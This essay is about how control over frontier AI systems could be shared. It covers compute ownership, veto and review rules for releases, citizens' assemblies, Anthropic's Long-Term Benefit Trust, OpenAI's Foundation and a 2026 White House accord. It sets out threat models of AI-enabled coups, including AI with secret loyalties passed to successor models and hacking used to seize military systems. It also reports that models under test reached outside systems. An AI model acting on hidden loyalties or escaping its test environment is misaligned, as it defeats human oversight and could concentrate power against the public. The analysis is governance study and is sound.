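# How political control over a few powerful AI systems could be shared in practice

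## Who controls the leading AI systems now

A handful of companies, nearly all of them American, train the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Their executives decide what a new system may do, who may use it and when it goes on sale. Boards, investors, the US government, chipmakers and the cloud companies that own the data centres can constrain those executives. Users and voters have almost no direct say, although economies are coming to depend on these systems. Researchers, and lately some of the executives, have proposed that more people should share the decisions.

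### What counts as control

Political control over an AI system is the power to decide how people build, release, use or stop it, and the means to enforce that decision. Someone who objects to a company's plans controls the decision if the company has to obey, but has at most some influence if the company can carry on regardless, even after a formal consultation. Control is shared when there is at least one important decision that no single company, official or government can make alone.

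A government can use an AI system without controlling it. A ministry that pays for an AI service can build its work around it, but the seller can still change the product or cut it off. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls this "dependency" and warns that the countries where the systems originate could copy sensitive data, hold back the best capabilities or threaten to end the service. A public stake in an AI company can bring a share of the profits, but it gives no say in the company's decisions unless the shares carry votes, so the terms of the stake matter at least as much as its size.

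A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company or public body that trains it. Training is the long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it, for instance by removing its refusals. Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run models. Release is the decision to let outsiders use a model. A developer can sell access while keeping the weights on its own machines, or publish the weights, after which nobody can recall them. The model specification is the document that sets out how the model should behave, whose instructions it follows and what it must refuse.

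### Who holds the levers

Developers write each model's specification, train the model and choose when to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have led for some time. As of April 2025, no other company had ever topped the leaderboard of GPQA Diamond, a hard benchmark, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, also have the computing power to compete. Developers use their models internally for months before releasing them, so their staff have access to better models than the public does.

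Boards and owners have authority over the executives. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory answer to large parent companies. Anthropic has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can remove board members and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*. The power to dismiss them counts as control by the test above, but it lets one small group govern an even smaller one. When a television interviewer asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025).

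The US government has stronger powers over AI exports than over AI at home. It restricts chip exports, and TweakTown reported in June 2026 that the government had recently banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Domestic legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, apart from some state laws, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, while the Democrats, who take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, have called for it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block the deployment of unsafe systems "in a narrow way" (Good Morning America, *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, 2026).

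Compute is the easiest source of control to measure, though estimates differ. Abecassis and colleagues gave the United States about 75% of world compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Their American and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, and describe clusters of chips as of May 2025. The clusters in their chart add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by autumn 2025 at roughly 16 million, so the familiar 75-15-5 split is based on less than a tenth of the hardware.

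Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks chips through customs and production records, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers which companies own them. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the US share of global AI computing power above 70% in the first half of 2026.

| What the estimate measures | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
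| Location of chip clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Where compute has ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| New compute, first half of 2026 | 78% | no figure | 何 |
| Ownership, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |

The American share looks stable or rising, and the Chinese share is probably lower than the blueprint suggested. China owns about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 5% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weak. The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Counting them would raise the Chinese share of a world total of about 20 million from 5% to around 8%, or to 13% at the top of the range.

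AI compute is concentrated by company as well as by country. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from Google, a competitor, and in 2026 it also agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, another competitor. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A company that rents compute to a developer cannot rewrite the developer's model specification, but it could leave the developer without machines when the contract ends.

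Control is even more concentrated further up the supply chain. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of world compute, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Ruberry (2026) reported in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China has about 90% of the rare earths that semiconductors require. These positions let their holders slow AI development but don't give them any say over how a finished model behaves.

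Chinese developers are the main group outside American jurisdiction, and they have far fewer resources. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce under 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the six leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet models such as DeepSeek's are not far behind in quality, and anyone can download their weights. A plan that shared control over every American developer would not cover the downloaded copies.

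### The argument for sharing control

Leaders have always depended on people who can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot and clerks who will process orders, and a chief executive needs engineers. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence, because a leader could replace the staff with systems that obey one person. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes "powerful AI" that would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. Its developer could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

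Forethought's claim, published in April 2025, concerns AI systems far more capable than those available then, and it assumes that armies and governments would use them. Such systems would not automatically obey their owners, since a developer can train a model to put the law above its owner's wishes. But Forethought expects pressure to make them obey. In one of its scenarios, officials rush to buy military robots during a crisis, and the makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first.

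Someone who alone commanded such a workforce could act without anyone's consent. The AI systems might obey that person openly, or they might have a secret loyalty. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive tells the company's AI systems to hide an allegiance in the next generation of models, those models pass it on to their successors, and the army eventually buys one. Exclusive access might be enough without any tampering, because a person with far better hacking tools than everyone else could seize military systems that others had built. The plotter would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

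This is extrapolation, and its evidence is thin in places. Forethought relies on scenarios, the history of coups and laboratory demonstrations of models that conceal their aims. It judged the deception seen at the time to be basic and easy to discover. Much of the argument's force comes from the consequences of a successful coup, since a ruler who needs no supporters would be very hard to remove.

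Handing the system to a government does not solve the problem, because a head of state could misuse it in the same ways. In a September 2026 interview about his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei said that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company, and that he would rather trust a combination of democratically elected governments. The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026) quoted him as unsure about "handing over" but in favour of "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance".

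"Oversight" can describe the work of a committee that only reads reports or of one that can halt a release, but only the second committee has control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what should happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) came to dominate the world. AGI is AI able to do essentially all economically useful human work. According to the note, private ownership would leave power with the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. Governments have more legitimacy, and several governments together offer better protection against autocracy than one.

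Critics raise two objections to joint governance. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, and that voters would reject it if asked. Sharing control of the machines once they exist would come too late to answer that objection. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a system that rich democracies design and then present to everyone else is unlikely to win the cooperation it needs. China's cooperation matters in practice because it has AI developers of its own.

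### Competition as the alternative

The premises above are reasons against giving one party sole control. They do not show that a joint body should have control instead, because a market with several strong developers also has no sole controller. There is a serious case for relying on competition under ordinary law, and Forethought supplies a good part of it, despite its worry about the companies.

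AI developers of similar strength can check one another. An army that buys from several developers can use one company's systems to monitor another's, and an auditor can use one model to look for secret loyalties in a second. If a single project built all the leading systems, these checks would be nearly impossible. Its staff would know far more than any outsider about how to plant and detect secret loyalties, and the AI systems that carried out its internal audits might be compromised. Every ministry and regiment would depend on one supplier, so one flaw would affect all of them. Competition also gives companies a commercial reason to sell their best capabilities widely, which a monopoly would lack whoever sat on its board.

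The law also constrains AI developers better when the state has no stake in them. Courts, competition authorities and legislatures can act against an independent company, whereas governments that jointly ran the only project would be regulating themselves. Customers and engineers who dislike one developer can go to another. Under a joint project they could only vote, and a faction that won enough votes would control the whole system at once. Competition also already exists, so it requires no treaty. Some writers would spread power more widely by building AI that strengthens individual workers and runs on local machines. In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht is sympathetic to this idea but doubts that it is politically feasible, because fully autonomous systems may earn more and governments rarely give up a means of control once they understand its importance.

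How well competition protects people depends on how many competitors remain and how closely matched they stay. Forethought expects fewer competitors because training costs keep rising and the first company to automate AI research could pull ahead of the rest. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two developers together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples. Their combined share grows by a third each year, passing 40% after two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. Two companies are still better than one, but they are a weak check on each other if their interests align.

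Competition also does little to limit power inside each company. Five rival chief executives could each replace their staff with obedient AI systems, and Forethought considers this danger serious even if several companies are equally advanced. Competition doesn't spread power between countries either. The five best-equipped developers all answer to the US government, so a president able to commandeer one could probably commandeer the others, and voters in Germany or India have no more say over five American companies than over one. Forethought concedes that a central project, without rivals to race, could spend more on safety and guard its model weights better.

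Forethought argues against centralising AI development unless other risks require it, and in the meantime wants authority divided within companies and between companies and governments. Control can be shared this way in a market with several developers, because two or more parties can hold a veto over dangerous releases at each one. Even the joint project outlined in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would give countries other than the United States a say in only a few decisions. A central project could preserve some competition by letting several organisations sell access to the models it trains.

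## Choosing which decisions to share, and with whom

Two parties can share control over an AI developer without running it together. A developer makes thousands of decisions about a frontier model, and most of them don't need to be shared. The ones worth sharing are those that could give someone lasting power or cause irreparable harm. Seven stand out: starting a large training run, setting the model specification, using a model for AI research, releasing it, handing over its weights, allowing soldiers or police to use it, and shutting it down.

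### Permission, a right to stop, and review

Outsiders can take part in a decision before, during or after it. Under joint permission, the developer cannot act until the required parties agree. Under a right to stop, the developer tells the others what it is doing and goes ahead unless they stop it. Under review afterwards, the developer decides alone, keeps records and answers later to someone who can punish it or change the rules. Review gives outsiders control only over later decisions, because the developer has already acted on this one.

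The choice between joint permission and a right to stop matters most when the outsiders are slow, divided or absent, because the developer can't proceed without joint permission but can carry on if nobody uses a right to stop. Joint permission suits decisions that are hard to undo and can wait. A right to stop suits work that lasts weeks or months and that the outsiders can observe. Review suits decisions that someone has to make within minutes, or that are too frequent to approve one by one.

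| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Time available | Secrets outsiders would need | What a sole holder could do | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Yes, unless the weights leak | Months | Size of the run, some methods | Build a lead that nobody else can see | Right to stop |
| Model specification | The text easily, a trained model less so | Months | Few | Make models loyal to itself | Joint permission for basic principles |
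| Use for AI research | No, the developer keeps what it learns | Continuous | Many trade secrets | Pull away from every rival | Right to stop |
| Release as a paid service | Mostly | Weeks | Results of danger tests | Expose the public, or keep the best model for itself | Right to stop, or permission if the danger is extreme |
| Handing over weights | No | Months | The recipient's security | Arm an ally | Joint permission |
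| Military or police use | Contracts yes, deaths no | Months for a type of use, minutes for an operation | Classified plans | Use force or spy without consent | Joint permission for types of use, review for operations |
| Stopping a system | Usually | Minutes | Few | Cut off rivals, or refuse to stop | Review afterwards |

An owner can abandon a training run at any point, so a right to stop protects outsiders nearly as well as a licence would, and it delays fewer harmless projects. But outsiders have to know the run exists, so developers must announce large runs in advance. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a stricter rule, under which the members of a joint project would ban frontier training everywhere else. Every frontier model would then need joint permission, but the ban would also remove rivals who might catch the project's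 mistakes.

Decisions about using AI for AI research are harder to share, because engineers put models to work on the next model all day and outsiders see very little of it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that policymakers have no reliable way to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development, and that tests tied to a release may not show this. It proposes that accredited outside assessors measure the speedup periodically and report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The plan doesn't give the assessors or CAISI the power to halt the research. That power would need a trigger that everyone had accepted beforehand, such as a measured rate of progress above which the developer pauses until the assessors catch up.

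The leading developers publish their specifications, so the specification involves few secrets. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on its vision for its Claude models. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, businesses building on its models work within those limits, and users direct the model within what remains.

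Joint permission would cause little delay here, since the two main versions of Anthropic's constitution date from 2023 and January 2026. It need only cover basic principles, such as whose orders prevail in a conflict and what a model must always refuse. Forethought likewise would require a special majority for decisions about the fundamental parts of the specification, deployment and the release of weights. Joint permission must also cover every model the developer trains. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit its constitution, so outsiders could approve a sound document that does not cover the most dangerous uses.

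Handing over a model's weights is the clearest case for requiring joint permission, because nobody can take them back and there is seldom a reason to hurry. This applies to a private transfer to a ministry or an allied country as much as to publication.

A company's right to refuse military work may have little effect once an army depends on its model. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it ordinarily reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Despite a government-wide ban, American commanders used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets in the strikes on Iran that followed,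 because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove.

Abiri, a law professor, concludes that legislatures, treaties and the public should decide whether AI may identify bombing targets, rather than leaving the answer to depend on one chief executive's courage. A parliament can make such decisions for types of use, such as whether the police may use AI to search everyone's messages, because it has months to debate them. In an individual operation, a commander may have only minutes to decide and may rely on intelligence that few people are allowed to see, so outsiders can only review the decision afterwards, from logs that the army cannot edit.

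The main danger in stopping an AI system is delay. A mistaken stop usually interrupts service for only a few hours, though it would do far more harm in a hospital that relied on the model. It therefore makes sense to let any of several parties stop a system alone and justify the decision afterwards, and to require joint permission for the restart, which can wait. Forethought would give the leaders of all the founding countries access to off switches in a joint project's data centres. Companies are also developing their own tools. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a way to "track and stop AI workloads", on its *Safety* page.

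### One release under each rule

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to sell access from 1 April, expecting sales of $20 million a day. People can get around the model's refusals and obtain help with attacks on water systems, but outside testers need 45 days, until 15 April, to discover this.

Under joint permission, sales cannot start before 15 April. The testers find the flaw and the developer repairs it before any customer uses the model. Under a right to stop, sales start on 1 April and the testers halt them on 15 April, so attackers have 14 days to exploit the flaw. If the only safeguard is a review due on 30 June, attackers have 90 days unless the developer acts on its own. The reviewers can then impose a fine or stricter rules for the next model.

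If the model had been sound, joint permission would have cost the developer 14 days of sales, or $280 million, without preventing any harm. If one model in 50 has such a flaw, the developer loses an average of $14 billion in sales for each flawed model caught, so waiting is worth the money only if 14 days of exposure would do more damage than that. Bad tax advice would do far less, and help with starting a pandemic would do far more. If the developer publishes the weights, joint permission is worth having for much smaller dangers, because a halt on 15 April would not recall the copies already downloaded and attackers could use the flaw for as long as they liked.

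A compulsory test before release can still leave the developer in sole control. OpenAI wants CAISI to test the most capable models but not to approve or block them, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. If the deadline were 30 days, the sale in the example would begin on 1 April, when the tests were about two-thirds done. The government veto that Amodei favours would end the developer's sole control. Anthropic (2026), in *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, also proposes a power to recall dangerous models after release.

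### Who could take part

Governments have classified intelligence, technical staff and the power to enforce an order, so they are hard to leave out of decisions about releases and weights. They also buy military AI, and in the dispute over Claude the government punished its supplier for setting limits. Legislatures are better placed to approve types of use, because they debate in public and voters can replace their members, but they are too slow to judge a release three weeks away. Courts can bind both companies and governments, but they have to wait for someone to bring a case and then apply existing law, so they are most useful for review.

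Employees know the most and can act the soonest. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown. Employees have a strong claim to raise an alarm but a weaker one to decide what happens, because nobody elected them and their pay depends on the company's success.

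Users are far more numerous. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. A vote among users would leave out people who lose a job to AI without ever using it, and it would give enthusiasts too much weight. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that about 6% used AI every day both at work and in their private lives. This group was disproportionately young, male and urban. Compared with other respondents, they trusted AI companies more and were less likely to want AI slowed down, but were about as likely to want government involvement.

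Random selection reduces this bias. A citizens' assembly is a group of people drawn by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations. In 2024 Taiwan texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what it should do about fraudulent online advertisements made with AI. According to Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, the organisers chose 447 people who matched the population statistically and seated them at tables of ten, where an idea went forward only if its author convinced the other nine. Snohomish County in Washington state used a smaller group to consider how its government should use AI. Over three weekends, 40 residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. People can still ignore an invitation, so even a good lottery favours those with time and interest.

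People in countries with no AI industry have the least power, because they have no chips to withhold and no vote in the countries where the developers are based. Forethought proposes a joint project with nine founding countries. It admits that this list is unjust to most of the world's population, but doubts that the United States would accept a broader one. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) argues for a worldwide assembly. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began publishing proposals in 2026, wants citizens' deliberation at the centre of international AI governance.

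Landemore and Tang want a global assembly to help set the pace of AI development. They reason that each developer and each country would prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but will race if it doubts that the others will slow down. Evaluators who are hired by the developers and apply the developers' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government, so someone independent has to confirm that everyone is keeping to the agreement. An assembly would be independent of companies and states, but it is far from clear that the US and Chinese governments would trust it on a matter they consider vital to their security.

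### Advice and binding votes

A public vote binds a company only if a contract, charter or law requires the company to follow it and someone can enforce that requirement. Otherwise the vote is advice, though it has more influence if the company must publish its reasons for rejecting it.

Even ambitious proposals are often only advisory. Landemore suggests a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, which could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then improve the draft through online discussions, and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could replace the draft. No court could enforce the final text. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which signatories violate daily but which gives critics a standard to cite.

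Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council that would come closer to making a real decision. A representative group of 100 Americans would serve for two years after a three-month briefing and select three constitutions for AI models. They would choose from a pool supplied partly by the AI companies and could not draft a constitution themselves, so whoever filled the pool would have a good deal of control over the outcome.

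### What public-input trials have changed

Anthropic ran the best-known trial in 2023. It asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to vote on rules for a chatbot and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each, or about 3% of the statements (Anthropic, 2023). Most statements had broad support, although the voting software identified two groups with differing opinions. Anthropic turned the results into a public constitution of 75 principles, whose values overlapped by about 50% with those in the constitution Anthropic had written itself.

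In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri points out that a 50% overlap between the two constitutions is also a 50% divergence. That is fair, but a principle missing from Anthropic's list doesn't necessarily conflict with it, and the known differences are mild. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Abiri's stronger complaint is that Anthropic's 79-page constitution of January 2026 makes no reference to the experiment. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote that constitution with input from outside experts and from Claude.

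OpenAI also began in 2023, when it funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, considers the results far too small for a company of OpenAI's reach. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* later mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and in August 2025 the company published a fuller successor, *Collective alignment*.

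For that study, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each. They did not read the Model Spec. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and the participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system separately turned disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

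The 80% figure probably overstates how well the Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that the AI model that did the ranking had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have favoured popular answers whatever the Spec required. All the participants could read English, which most people in the world cannot. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the hierarchy of instructions, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all others. The company amended the text but reported no test of how a model's behaviour changed, and it did not ask the participants whether the amendments matched their wishes.

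Some other exercises have reached more people but were further from any decision about a model. Landemore reports that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week in 2025. They described how they used AI and what they hoped it would do, much as the 51,993 Americans in the later survey did. In 2022, Meta held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. It later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. Landemore regards these as proof that large-scale deliberation works and wants Meta to make such deliberation permanent. The companies chose the questions in all these trials and could ignore the answers.

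### Does the public know enough?

Most people cannot tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and voting would not help them find out. The essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* therefore leaves technical incidents to specialists. Diagnosis also has to be quick, while assemblies meet over long periods, and some of the evidence would be dangerous to circulate.

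Decisions about values need a different kind of knowledge. Testers might estimate that a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of helping someone commit a mass killing. They cannot learn from their training whether faster medical research would justify that risk, or whose lives should count. A virologist has no more authority on these questions than a bus driver. The same is true of many defaults in a specification, such as how frankly a model should discuss a religion or a politician.

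Values and facts are hard to separate in practice. The people in OpenAI's study judged each answer in isolation, so they could approve of erotic content without considering the safety of children. OpenAI's reviewers also had to ask whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation, and whether the model could reliably infer what a user intended. These are factual questions whose answers could reasonably change someone's vote. A briefing can supply the answers, but this gives influence to whoever writes it. In the plan for a council of 100 citizens, experts from government and industry would compile the briefing, so it would be wise to let their critics write part of it.

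Using AI to summarise public opinion adds another source of bias. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society.

In Anthropic's survey, 43% of Americans trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, compared with 20% for the federal government and 15% for AI companies. The question covered AI development and use in general, so the results don't establish whether people would leave value judgements to experts as well as safety tests.

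An assembly could also have a role in emergencies without managing them. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends that citizens set limits on emergency action in advance and judge afterwards whether officials respected them. This would suit the power to stop a system, because officials have to use it before anyone can consult the public.

The contested defaults that the 2025 study identified, such as political content, are probably the best place to try a binding vote. Voters would need little secret information, and the developer could correct a mistake in the next revision. Safety testers could keep a right to object if a rule would unlock a dangerous capability. It is hard to decide whose citizens should vote, since an assembly in one country would be setting defaults for users in many others. OpenAI has raised the possibility of several sets of defaults reflecting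 different values. This would suit political or sexual content but would not work for help with weapons, because the victims may live in a country that voted for the stricter rule.

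## Sharing control inside the company: boards, trusts and embedded evaluators

A company can take decisions away from its chief executive without a new law. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, limits their powers and can dismiss them. This check is weak when the chief executive also picks the directors, as a founder with enough votes can. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given much of the power to choose directors to people whose job is to protect the company's mission rather than its profits.

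### How a charter can bind a chief executive

Suppose a company wants to prevent its chief executive from deciding alone to release a dangerous model. It starts with its charter, the founding document, because executives could rewrite an ordinary internal policy when it became inconvenient. The charter has to name the decision, such as releasing any model that fails a particular test, and require a committee's consent for it.

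The committee's independence depends on who appoints its members and who can dismiss them. The members also need to get test results directly from the staff who ran the tests, since a chief executive who controls what they know can usually get their consent. The charter must make the arrangement hard to repeal, because otherwise shareholders who dislike a refusal can abolish the committee and do what it refused to approve.

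Even then, having the legal power to make a decision may not be enough to enforce it. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and the directors could not run the company without them. Altman was back within five days.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh shareholders' profits alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty allows directors to put safety before profit but rarely forces them to. Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

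The trustees control a class of stock, Class T, that earns no money but carries the right to elect and remove some directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust could at first elect one of the five directors, then two, then three, as time passed and the company reached certain milestones. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined it.

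Trustees serve one-year terms. When Anthropic announced an earlier appointment, it said that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic" and that no trustee has a financial stake in the company. This process keeps investors from choosing the trustees, but it also means no government, employee or member of the public votes for them.

A trust with the right to appoint most of a company's directors can lose its voting majority when one of its seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), lists the company's seven board seats as they stood in early October 2026. The Trust filled four, ordinary shareholders two and investors with preferred shares one. But one of the Trust's seats was vacant, so its three directors sat with three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. Because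 the chief executive breaks ties, Dario Amodei could win any vote that divided the two groups until the trustees filled the vacancy.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) leaves the Trust with the power to elect a majority of the board, but it also gives the founders more power. A company owned by the seven co-founders will receive a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The founders will therefore be able to choose the directors whom the Trust does not elect, which would be three of the seven if the board stays the same size. Employees will receive Class E stock, which has votes on only a few matters.

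Outsiders have long argued about who can overrule the trustees. The early critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A sequel, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, took the voting thresholds from the charter but did not withdraw the concerns. In the charter as it stood in October 2026, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares would require the trustees' consent. Any power to dissolve the Trust must therefore lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

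In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), an analysis of the company's stock-market filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

Suppose the trustees learn that the company plans to release a model in three weeks that they consider too dangerous. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions, but its stock carries no vote on matters put to shareholders generally, so it acts mainly through the board. The trustees can urge the directors they elected to halt the release, and can replace any who refuse. The new directors could then halt it or dismiss Amodei. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders could defeat this only with the employees' support, so the employees would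 decide the most serious disputes. This is a real check on one person, though three weeks is not long to replace directors. The check also depends on trustees looking for technical danger, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and that nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still legally controls the business. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, but its control comes from its sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and its power to remove them.

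The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, attached conditions to the change. They supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the plan. Delaware's Kathy Jennings set out her terms in a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model would otherwise qualify. The company must also notify the attorneys general before significantly changing its governance.

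OpenAI's committee can therefore stop a release directly, while Anthropic's trustees would normally have to work through directors. The attorneys general can also sue, so someone outside the company can enforce the terms. The main weakness is that the Foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves. When the agreement took effect, all of them, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The conditions called for at least two Foundation directors who were not on the Group's board within a year.

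A power to halt releases also does not prevent harm that a model causes before its release. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that models under test reached outside systems. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the New York Times found executives at OpenAI had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its incident. A committee can act on such warnings only if staff can reach it without going through the executives.

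### The White House accord

These incidents led to an agreement that covers more of the industry. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Elon Musk. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

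The companies' accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about a page long. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. Each company accepts responsibility for its own technology and promises four layers of controls and audits. The accord contained no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force in December.

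| Layer | What each company promises | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
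| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess the same controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
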